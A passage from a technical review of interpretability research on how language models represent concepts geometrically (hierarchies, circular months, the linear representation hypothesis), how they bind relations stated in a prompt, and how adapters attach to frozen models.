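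A change of coordinates can make the two vectors coincide. The model's predictions stay the same if every γ is multiplied by an invertible matrix *A* and every λ by the transpose of its inverse. In the example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The gender and language steps become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the vector for changing gender becomes (1, 0). Reading and changing gender now use the same vector, and the two concepts are at right angles. Park and colleagues call a way of measuring angles that does this for all independently variable concepts a causal inner product. They estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors, which makes them vary equally in all directions:

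$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

This assumes that knowing the language of a word picked at random from the vocabulary is little help in predicting its gender. Many other inner products would satisfy the same assumption, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among them. The angle between two concepts therefore depends partly on convention, which matters when angles are used as evidence.

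### Animals, mammals and birds

The first paper's definition doesn't cover "is an animal", because that concept has no natural counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts. Under its definition, adding the animal vector to a hidden state must make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different animals. A vector that also favoured mammals over birds would mix "animal" with "mammal".

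This requirement means that all animal words must have the same dot product *b* with the animal direction. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", moving in that direction would favour dogs over cats. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues then give the animal vector the length *b*. Earlier definitions fixed only a direction, but subtracting one concept from another also requires lengths.

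Two dimensions are enough to show the resulting shape. Put all mammal words at (1, 1), all bird words at (1, −1) and everything else at (0, 0). The vectors that meet the definition are

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} = (1,0),\quad \ell_{\text{mammal}} = (1,1),\quad \ell_{\text{bird}} = (1,-1)$$

For example, the mammal vector has a dot product of 2 with every mammal word and 0 with every bird word. The steps from animal to mammal, (0, 1), and from mammal to bird, (0, −2), are both perpendicular to the animal vector. The mammal vector itself is not, because it is the sum of the animal vector and the step from animal to mammal.

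The paper proves that this perpendicular relation holds whenever the vectors exist. It also holds further down the hierarchy, so the step from mammal to dog is perpendicular to the step from animal to mammal. Alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form a solid with one corner for each, which in the natural case is a tetrahedron.

To test this, the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges English words into "is a" hierarchies. They took the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B. For each category, they estimated a vector from some of its words, then projected the remaining members and random words onto it. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most noun categories, the remaining members averaged close to 1 and the random words close to 0. The pattern disappeared when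 they shuffled the vectors among the words. Results for Llama 3 8B were largely similar.

### Made-up categories can be perpendicular too

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), found the same right angles without a hierarchy to explain them, both for categories of random, unrelated objects and for animal categories in an untrained model with random unembedding vectors.

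According to the critique, the perpendicularity comes from whitening and the number of dimensions. If a vocabulary had no more words than the vectors have dimensions, whitening could make every word's vector perpendicular to every other's. For example, three such words, *a*, *b* and *c*, could have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If we declare that they form a category with *a* as a subcategory, the category's vector is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Its dot product with *a* and its squared length are both ⅓, so the step from the category to the subcategory is exactly perpendicular to the category, whatever the words mean.

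Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be perpendicular. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so vectors are nearly perpendicular by default.

This objection does not apply to the test on the remaining words. In the example, a category vector estimated from *a* and *b* alone would be (½, ½, 0), and *c* would score 0 on it instead of 1. With real animal words, the remaining ones can score close to 1 only if the words have something in common. The evidence that "is an animal" has a vector is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a hierarchy makes vectors perpendicular.

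Another of the critique's examples is less convincing. Words for joy scored around zero on the direction for sadness, although one might expect opposites to score below zero. But under Park and colleagues' definition, any word that isn't about sadness should score zero. The example does show that the definition doesn't capture opposition, which is a limitation for anyone who wants to steer a model both ways along one direction.

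### Hierarchies from co-occurrence

Even if the right angles don't need a special explanation, the grouping of animals, mammals and birds does. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive this grouping from the normalised co-occurrence table that explains word2vec's analogies. They assume that the average entry for two words depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet and falls as that number grows. In their data, it falls roughly exponentially.

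Take the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", and suppose the table has 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two plants or two animals, and 0.2 for a plant with an animal:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.2&0.2\\0.5&1&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&1&0.5\\0.2&0.2&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors are easy to check by multiplication:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 | nothing |
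| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.1 | plants from animals |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | flower from tree |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | bird from fish |

The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones because words in the same branch co-occur more often than words in different branches. Since word2vec keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, it separates plants from animals before it separates birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove this ordering for binary trees of any depth.

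They tested it on thousands of small WordNet trees, each with 15 words, leaving out ambiguous words. The leading patterns in word2vec's vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the predicted ones much better than shuffled labels did. Park and colleagues' argument doesn't predict this order from broad to fine, or that the same shapes should appear in word2vec.

Nava and Wyart calculated the cosine between an animal-like parent vector and the step to its child. It was close to zero but not exactly zero, even in a version of the theory without noise. For random parents, it was far from zero. That comparison is weak evidence, as Lee and colleagues point out about a similar test in Park and colleagues' work. If a child's vector **m** and a random parent's vector **r** are unrelated and equal in length, **m** · **r** is about zero, so the step **m** − **r** has a cosine of about −0.71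 with **r**. A random parent will therefore fail the test even if there is nothing special about the real one.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because it is useful. The word2vec results support the claim that usefulness isn't needed to explain the arrangement. These results don't show whether a transformer uses the arrangement once it exists, and the theory doesn't cover how transformers train.

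### Hierarchies of people and places

All of these tests use unembedding vectors and single tokens, so they can't show how a model represents the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, or what happens in the layers before the last. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studies both. It builds on Chanin and colleagues' method of inverting LREs to get a direction for each concept, such as "part of Japan".

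They fitted a separate map for each type of entity and each level of the hierarchy, such as from cities to countries. They tested each map on held-out branches. For example, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested on Asia and Africa. Accuracy is the share of entities whose hidden state matches the correct parent's direction best. To measure causality, they made the same kind of edit as Chanin and colleagues, swapping one parent's direction for another's at every layer.

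| | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 70% | 53% | 88% | 96% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, causality | 65% | 12% | 64% | 52% | 53% |
| Qwen3 14B, accuracy | 76% | 58% | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B, causality | 55% | 12% | 25% | 46% | 12% |

The controls rule out simple explanations. Shuffling the parents' labels cut accuracy to below 2% in all four models tested, and edits of the same size in random directions almost never worked in Llama 3.1 8B. But information that can be read from a model can't always be used to control its output. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified an organism's parent 80% of the time, yet only 12% of the edits changed the answer.

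For Leping, a Chinese city, the directions in Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly gave India as the country but correctly gave Asia as the continent. For "dolphin", they gave the right group, Cetacea, but then placed it among the fish. Either level can be readable without the other, so the model's hidden states evidently encode more than the immediate parent.

Sakata and colleagues also found that each domain has its own low-dimensional subspace, though the arrangement inside it is similar across domains. When they changed only an entity's immediate parent, the model's predictions about higher levels sometimes changed to match, but success varied by domain and model. This is a partial exception to the pattern in fact editing, where changing a city often leaves the country unchanged.

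### Why the months form a circle

Months form a cycle, with December next to January, rather than a branching hierarchy. Karkada and colleagues show that the word vectors for months form a circle if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and suppose the table has 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring months and 0 for all other pairs. Multiplying this table by a list of values *v* gives, for month *i*,

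$$(Mv)_i = v_i + 0.5\,v_{i-1} + 0.5\,v_{i+1}$$

where the numbering wraps around at the end of the year. Now let the values follow a wave that repeats once a year, $v_i = \cos(30^\circ i)$. The identity cos(*a* − *b*) + cos(*a* + *b*) = 2 cos *a* cos *b* gives

$$(Mv)_i = \big(1 + \cos 30^\circ\big)\cos(30^\circ i) \approx 1.866\,v_i$$

So the cosine wave is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1.866. In March, for instance, the wave's value is 0.5 and its neighbours' values are 0.866 and 0. Adding half of each neighbour's value to March's gives 0.5 + 0.433 + 0 = 0.933, which is 1.866 times 0.5. The sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue.

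The argument doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If the table has an entry $c_d$ for months *d* steps apart, the months on either side at each distance pair up in the same way, and the eigenvalue for the yearly wave becomes

$$\lambda = c_0 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} c_d\cos(30^\circ d) - c_6$$

Apart from an overall scale, each month's vector therefore has the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\lambda}\,\big(\cos(30^\circ i),\ \sin(30^\circ i)\big)$$

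The twelve months are evenly spaced points on a circle. In the example, the constant pattern has the largest eigenvalue, 2, but it gives every month the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the shape. Waves that repeat twice a year have an eigenvalue of 1.5, and faster waves have smaller eigenvalues. These waves bend the circle into further dimensions, and researchers describe the bends as ripples.

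The months still form a circle even when they never co-occur in the data. Karkada and colleagues deleted all month-with-month entries from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia, and the resulting 1,000-dimensional vectors still placed the months on a circle in the right order. They left out May, which is also a verb. As with "king" and "queen", the information comes from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

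### Do models calculate with the circle?

A circle would be convenient for questions like "What is five months after November?", because adding five months means rotating by 150 degrees. A model would need both of the circle's dimensions to distinguish every month. If January is at angle zero, for example, December and February have the same cosine coordinate, 0.866, so a model that used only that coordinate couldn't tell them apart.

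An intervention can test whether a model calculates with the circle. If it does, rotating its hidden state for April by 60 degrees, to June's position, should change its answer for "five months after April" from September to November. Changing the hidden state by the same amount in other directions should have much less effect.

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied circular representations of days and months in the middle layers of language models. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) write in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these results show that a two-dimensional structure mediates the computation and that no single direction is enough.

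A model whose hidden states arrange the months in a circle doesn't necessarily solve calendar problems by rotating around it. *Arithmetic in the wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition. To find which month comes five months after November, a model working this way might compute 11 + 5 = 16 and then convert 16 to 4, or April. Karkada and colleagues cite both studies as examples of models using wave-like patterns to add.

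### Other curves, and a lattice

Years form an open curve instead of a closed one, because 1900 isn't next to 1999. The same theory explains this shape and why a linear probe can read a date from it. The curve's coordinates are waves of different frequencies, and a weighted sum of them can approximate a straight line. Each faster wave makes the estimate of the year more precise. For the 48 contiguous American states, the leading patterns vary slowly across the map, so a probe can recover latitude and longitude.

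Lee and colleagues list several stranger shapes. Studies have found spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. A recurrent network, an older design without attention, encoded a token's position in concentric layers like those of an onion.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes regions in place of points and curves. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", has a direction $d_m$, and a concept is the region where all its attributes are present:

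$$\mathcal{R}(Y) = \{v : v\cdot d_m \ge 0 \ \text{ for every attribute } m \text{ in } Y\}$$

Adding an attribute to a concept can only shrink its region. If a bird has feathers, lays eggs and can fly, and an eagle also hunts, then the eagle region lies inside the bird region. The relation "is a" therefore corresponds to one region containing another. Combining the attributes of two concepts gives the overlap of their regions, and a second operation gives the narrowest concept that covers both. With these two operations, the concepts form what mathematicians call a lattice.

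Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice, so the proof that one exists is limited support for the proposal. The proposal depends on whether linear directions recover the right attributes and whether the resulting order matches real categories. Xiong reports evidence for both in five WordNet domains. But GPT-4o chose and labelled the attributes, so the tests partly measure agreement between language models. Strict regions also have trouble with exceptions such as penguins, and Xiong uses graded membership in practice.

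### One hypothesis or several?

Whether the circle of months contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues count it as evidence against the strong version, which holds that models represent all features as directions. Yao and colleagues see no conflict with linearity itself, since linear algebra covers planes as well as lines. No counterexample can refute the weak version, which holds that models represent some features as directions, because it allows for features that aren't directions.

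Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in when two sets of vectors count as the same representation. Stretching all the vectors along one axis keeps parallel steps parallel, and a suitably adjusted probe still works, but it doesn't preserve right angles. The claim that two concepts are perpendicular is therefore stronger than the claim that a probe can read them, and it requires justifying a particular way of measuring angles.

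The claims also concern different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores them all as lists of numbers. In the earlier example, the vector for reading gender was (1, 0) and the vector for changing it was (1, −1). A change of coordinates transforms the two differently. Yao and colleagues find researchers switching between such objects without saying so. One well-known study of how models refuse harmful requests added a vector to hidden states and, separately, removed the vector's direction from them. The vector's length affects the first intervention but not the second. Both interventions worked, but together they don't establish a single "refusal direction" in one sense of the term.

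The main members of the family can fail in different ways:

| Claim | Coordinate changes that preserve it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs like king and queen differ by a common step | any invertible linear map | real pairs' steps are no more parallel than shuffled pairs' |
| A linear probe can read the concept | any invertible linear map, if the probe is adjusted | linear probes fail on new examples where nonlinear ones succeed |
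| Adding a vector changes only this concept | any invertible linear map, if the vector is adjusted | the output doesn't change, or unrelated concepts change too |
| Hidden states are sums of feature directions | any invertible linear map, if the directions are adjusted | the same directions can't rebuild hidden states on new text |
| The concept needs a plane, as months do | any invertible linear map, though the circle may become an ellipse | one direction works as well, or changes within the plane have no effect |
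| Parent concepts are perpendicular to refinements | only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling | made-up categories are just as perpendicular |

In some parts of a transformer, the architecture limits which claims about geometry make sense. For example, the angles between an attention head's keys aren't a property of what the model computes. Developers could multiply the head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the transpose of the inverse. This could change the angles, but in the basic design the model would give exactly the same outputs. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are real, but say that researchers have to show that the angles stay the same across training runs before drawing any general conclusion.

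Lee and colleagues add that a testable claim must specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether the information is claimed to be present or to be used. The choice of feature can determine the result. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% at telling whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

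## How does a model keep track of relations stated in the prompt?

A prompt can state relations that no model could have learned in training, such as which of two shapes on a page is red. Suppose it describes a red square and a blue circle, and the model represents the description by adding up the vectors for its concepts:

$$\text{red} + \text{square} + \text{blue} + \text{circle}$$

The description "blue square, red circle" gives the same sum, because the sum records which colours and shapes are present but not which colour goes with which shape. Recording these pairings is called binding. Cognitive scientists have long discussed how a neural network, usually the brain, could do it, and they call this the binding problem.

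A model needs more than directions for single concepts to keep track of relations. It could have a separate vector for "red square", but it would then need one for every combination of a property and an item. With 10,000 words and 20 grammatical roles, it would need 200,000 vectors, and nothing it learned about one combination would carry over to another.

### Four ways to bind

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys the proposed solutions, four of which matter most for language models.

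**Separate positions.** A transformer has a hidden state at every token, so it doesn't have to put the whole description into one vector. An attention head at "square" can copy information from "red", while the same head at "circle" copies from "blue". If the related words are far apart, a hidden state can instead contain a pointer to the other word's position:

$$t_i + A_r\,p_j$$

Here $t_i$ is the hidden state at token *i*, $p_j$ is a vector for position *j*, and the matrix $A_r$ marks the kind of relation.

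**Role-specific transformations.** A single vector can hold both pairs if the model transforms each colour according to the shape it belongs to:

$$A\,x + B\,y$$

Suppose red is the vector (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1). Suppose also that *A*, used for the square's colour, leaves a vector unchanged, and *B*, used for the circle's colour, doubles it. Adding the two resulting vectors gives (1, 2) for "red square, blue circle" and (2, 1) for "blue square, red circle". Wattenberg and Viégas point out that this gives the concept "red" two vectors, *A*·red and *B*·red, so an interpretability researcher searching for the direction for "red" may find both and mistake them for different concepts.

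**Identifying vectors.** The model can add matching label vectors to the hidden states of items that belong together, such as label 1 to "red" and "square" and label 2 to "blue" and "circle". This works only while the hidden states stay separate, because adding all four together would give the same total for "red square and blue circle" as for "red circle and blue square".

**Tensor products.** Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 that a network could multiply each item, which he called a filler, by a vector for its role. The tensor product of a filler **f** and a role **r** is the table of all products of their entries, $f r^\top$. Take the colours as fillers and the shapes as roles, with red and square both (1, 0) and blue and circle both (0, 1). The plain sum is (2, 2) for both descriptions, but the tensor products differ:

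$$\text{red square, blue circle:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{blue square, red circle:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each matrix by the vector for "square" gives the square's colour, which is (1, 0), or red, for the first matrix and (0, 1), or blue, for the second. This step, called unbinding, is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, even if they aren't perpendicular. For example, if the vector for "circle" were (1, 1), multiplying by (1, −1) would still give the square's colour.

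The drawback is size. If fillers and roles each had 4,096 dimensions, the table would have almost 17 million entries. Practical versions therefore use shorter vectors or compress the table with a matrix *W* and an offset:

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

For a fixed role, $W(f \otimes r)$ is just a matrix times **f**, so this formula is closely related to the role-specific transformations above.

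### Swapping the binding vectors

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found evidence that the LLaMA and Pythia models contain identifying vectors. Most of its experiments used LLaMA 30B and prompts about where two people live. In one prompt, for example, Alice might live in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, with neither city named. The model then had to output the city where one of them lived.

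They proposed that the hidden state for the *k*-th country is a sum of two parts, one for the country *a* and one for its place in the list of pairs:

$$\Gamma(a,k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

The hidden states for people have the same form, with their own binding vectors. If this is right, subtracting the average state of countries in the first pair from the average state of countries in the second pair should cancel the parts that represent the countries and leave $b(2) - b(1)$. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it to the state for France and subtracted it from the state for Thailand. This should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

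| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| swap the countries' binding vectors | 0% | 3% |
| swap the people's binding vectors | 0% | 1% |
| swap both | 97% | 99% |

The test compared only the two possible answers, so 0% accuracy means that the model had swapped them. The last row is the most convincing, because an intervention that merely damaged the hidden states would not restore the right answers when applied twice. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

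The binding vectors don't depend much on the subject matter. In prompts with three people, the researchers replaced the binding vectors with ones estimated from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for vectors from the original task and 30% with no binding vectors. The interventions also worked better in larger models.

Feng later developed a way to decode the bindings into statements such as WorksAs(Laura, physicist), as Leshinskaya and Webb report in *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, the summary of a 2025 symposium. The decoder was fitted to simple template sentences but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

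Models don't always use this mechanism, however. Feng and Steinhardt also gave Tulu, a model with 13 billion weights, multiple-choice options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". The hidden states at the end of "Negative" contained both the letter and the option. When they replaced the states for the end of that word and the following space with those from a prompt with the letters reversed, almost all the answers switched, even though those tokens were identical in both prompts. The model had bound the letter directly to the option, without a shared label.

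### Longer lists

Two or three pairs are an easy case. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that models combine three methods of retrieval. To separate them, they copied the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another:

- **Original:** "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- **Source of the copied state:** "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

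If the copied state contains the right pair's position in the list, the model should now answer "jam", from the second pair of the original. If it contains the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it contains a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie". The researchers call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, respectively.

(Feng and Steinhardt had found that shifting the tokens' apparent positions in the text made little difference. This is compatible with a positional mechanism, because the label for "second pair" is already part of the hidden state by then.)

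In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of a 20-item list but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring pairs, so the model had located the right pair only approximately. The other two mechanisms are more precise. The reflexive one is needed for questions like "Who loves tea?" because attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state at "Tim" can't contain the later word "tea".

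A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

When a model picks the wrong item, a probe can sometimes still read the right one from the model's hidden states. *Legible Failures* (2026) used the probe's answer to correct those states on an artificial task. This repaired 24.5–59.3% of the errors in four Pythia models, compared with 7.3–13.6% for random changes of the same size. In four other models it repaired at most 18.9%, so how well the method works depends heavily on where a model uses the information.

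### When the facts change

A prompt may also change the relations it has stated. In one standard test, the prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". A person might track these changes by keeping a running list of what is in each box.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found no list of which box holds each object in CodeLlama-13B. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the final "the". For objects mentioned in the prompt, probes for which box held the object were less than 30% accurate, with chance at about 12%. Probes for whether the object was in the box being asked about were nearly 90% accurate, with chance at 50%. The model evidently collects the relevant information once the question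 makes clear which box matters. Linear probes could miss a list stored in a nonlinear form, but the contrast between the two results is large.

The model also doesn't seem to apply the instructions one by one in successive layers. When an object is removed from a box, the model attaches a tag to the object that makes its word less likely for every box, not just the one it was removed from. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of error, which the model did make, and they fixed some of them by cancelling the tag. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traced how models update the bindings when two boxes swap contents, but only for a single swap.

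### Relations that the prompt only illustrates

The prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, big →" does not name a relation, yet a model can continue it with "small". At Leshinskaya and Webb's symposium, Gustaw Opiełka and Claire Stevenson reported that in such cases, models form a vector that represents the relation itself. Antonymy and translation each had a linear representation, mainly in a set of attention heads in the early to middle layers. These representations stayed much the same when the language changed or the question became multiple-choice, and interventions showed that they influenced the answer.

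The heads sometimes represented the right relation even when the model answered incorrectly, so an error doesn't prove that the model failed to identify the relation. The heads did not linearly encode "comes before" or "comes after", which suggests that this mechanism doesn't cover every relation a prompt can illustrate.

### Replacing hidden states with a formula

The experiments so far change one part of a hidden state. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tried to account for the whole state. They fitted the compressed tensor product formula to a network's representations, replaced those representations with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. They specified the fillers and roles, and training found their vectors, along with *W* and *b*.

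The first experiments used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks still got at least 97% of lists entirely right on average in every setting. Giving all letters the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, worked badly except when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

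The largest experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logical syllogisms
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing past tense to present
- turning statements into questions

For every layer, the formula replaced the hidden states of all input tokens except those in the wording that every prompt shared. In the best version, each token's state encoded that token and all earlier ones, with roles such as "subject noun, as represented at the object's adjective". Accuracy stayed close to the original on all six tasks, with the largest drop, 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

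The formula also specifies how to edit a hidden state. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtract the term for "polite" in its old role and add the term for it in the new role. The model should then respond as if the prompt had said "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Over 31 kinds of edit, this worked 90.3% of the time on average. Some examples:

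| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |

Editing the hidden states at a word was usually enough to replace it. Changing a word's role succeeded substantially less often unless the states at other tokens were edited too. A word's identity is therefore fairly local, while the sentence's structure is spread over many positions.

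### Does this mean that the network uses symbols?

One alternative is that the network has an unrelated vector for each combination, such as "scientist as subject". McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving certain combinations out when fitting the formula. If the combinations were unrelated, the formula could only guess where to put the leftover words, and with three of them it would be right one time in six. It did much better than that on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. (GPT-OSS itself may have met all the combinations in training, so the test doesn't show that it can handle new ones.)

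This is strong evidence that the hidden states combine fillers and roles systematically, and the edits show that the model's answers depend on the result. But the study leaves several things open:

- It describes the finished representations, not how the layers produce them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network ever calculates a tensor product.
- Many other binding schemes are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit doesn't identify which one the network uses.
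- People supplied the roles, and a formula with more detailed roles than the network's own could still fit.
- All the tasks were ones that a simple program could solve perfectly. Most ordinary language isn't like that.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks implement symbols only approximately. As part of their evidence, they trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from the hidden state at the full stop. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real hidden states but 96% from the formula's approximations. They interpret the real states as a noisy version of the structure that the formula expresses exactly.

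Tensor products also fit with the linear structure that simpler methods find. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that if a representation follows the formula, replacing one filler always adds the same vector, whatever the other fillers are. For number sequences, this gives the analogy

$$\langle 2\,1\,7\rangle - \langle 3\,1\,0\rangle + \langle 3\,5\,0\rangle = \langle 2\,5\,7\rangle$$

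Likewise, a linear probe that reads a sentence's subject performs an unbinding step. For simple sentences, the formula explained over 60% of the variance in the hidden states of three language models and over 90% in models built to produce sentence vectors.

Training data seems to determine whether such structure develops. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. They swapped the average hidden states for the roles A and B and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, it switched in 5% of cases, even though it could already solve new examples. It switched in 95% of cases with ten rules, and in close to 100% with two rules and at least 500 tokens.

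So a model can pass a test of abstract patterns without having abstract roles. The models with small vocabularies did develop such roles, but only after much longer training. MLPs without attention developed similar roles, which suggests that varied data matters more here than the transformer design.

### Learned in advance or assembled from the prompt

Answering Feng and Steinhardt's question about where Alice lives requires both kinds of relation. The model recalls the link from France to Paris from its weights and gets the link from Alice to France from the prompt, using a general method of binding people to countries that it learned in training.

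Relations introduced by a prompt fall outside the common explanation that training stores relations in token representations. The model holds them in temporary hidden states, but not always in the state of a single token. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the hidden states for one person with those for another, the model linked the new person to the old country, so the country's state evidently didn't contain the first person's name. With binding vectors, the relation is a match between two hidden states, which a later step, probably in an attention head, has to compare. In the multiple-choice task, by contrast, one token's state did contain both related items. In the box task, the model doesn't bring together the contents of a box until it processes a question about that box.

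## How is a separate network attached to a trained language model?

A transformer turns tokens into embeddings, embeddings into hidden states, and the last hidden state into scores for the next word. A developer can attach a separate network at any of these stages and leave the original weights frozen.

Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, describe three basic methods. Let $f_\theta$ be one layer of the trained model, with weights θ and input *x*, and let φ be the numbers that the developer trains. The developer can place extra vectors next to the input, pass the layer's output through a new function, or add a change to the weights:

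$$f_\theta([\varphi, x]),\qquad f_\varphi(f_\theta(x)),\qquad f_{\theta+\varphi}(x)$$

An attachment can also connect the model to a second model's hidden states through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one network and the keys and values from the other. Alternatively, it can change the model's output scores after the last layer.

| Where it connects | What the developer trains | Extra cost when the model runs |
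|---|---|---|
| before the first layer | vectors that enter alongside the prompt's embeddings | a longer input |
| between layers | a small network that updates the hidden state | an extra step in each layer |
| inside a weight matrix | a change to the matrix | none, once merged |
| at a second model's layers | projections and cross-attention | the second model has to run too |
| after the last layer | a module that adjusts the scores | the module has to run for every word |

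### Extra input vectors and adjusted scores

The extra input vectors don't have to match the embedding of any word. A developer can train them directly, or train a network that produces them from something other than text, such as an image or a recording.

*Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) tested whether such a network can move from one language model to another. It passed the output of a speech adapter trained for one frozen model through a linear map and into a second frozen model. With the best pair of models, the second transcribed speech as accurately as the first, with two reported word error rates of 3.22% and 7.53%, compared with 3.24% and 8.02%. But the map had to learn from the adapter's own output. Without that, practically none of the transcripts in 113 configurations had an error rate below 50%. So an attached network is specific to one model's vectors, even when a fairly simple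 conversion to another model's vectors exists.

*Universal Reasoner* (2025) attaches a network at the output, adding the scores of a separately trained reasoning module to those of a frozen model. Adding scores before the softmax multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the products to sum to 1. If the model gives "trumpet" 60% and "tuba" 40%, and the module gives them 20% and 80%, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, and the combined probabilities are about 27% and 73%. According to the paper, the frozen model's abilities limit what the module can achieve, and modules with conflicting goals can interfere with one another. Adding scores is also harder when the two networks use different tokenizers, because the scores then refer to different tokens.

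### Bottleneck adapters

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) put small networks called adapters inside the layers of a transformer. An adapter updates the hidden state *h* like this:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

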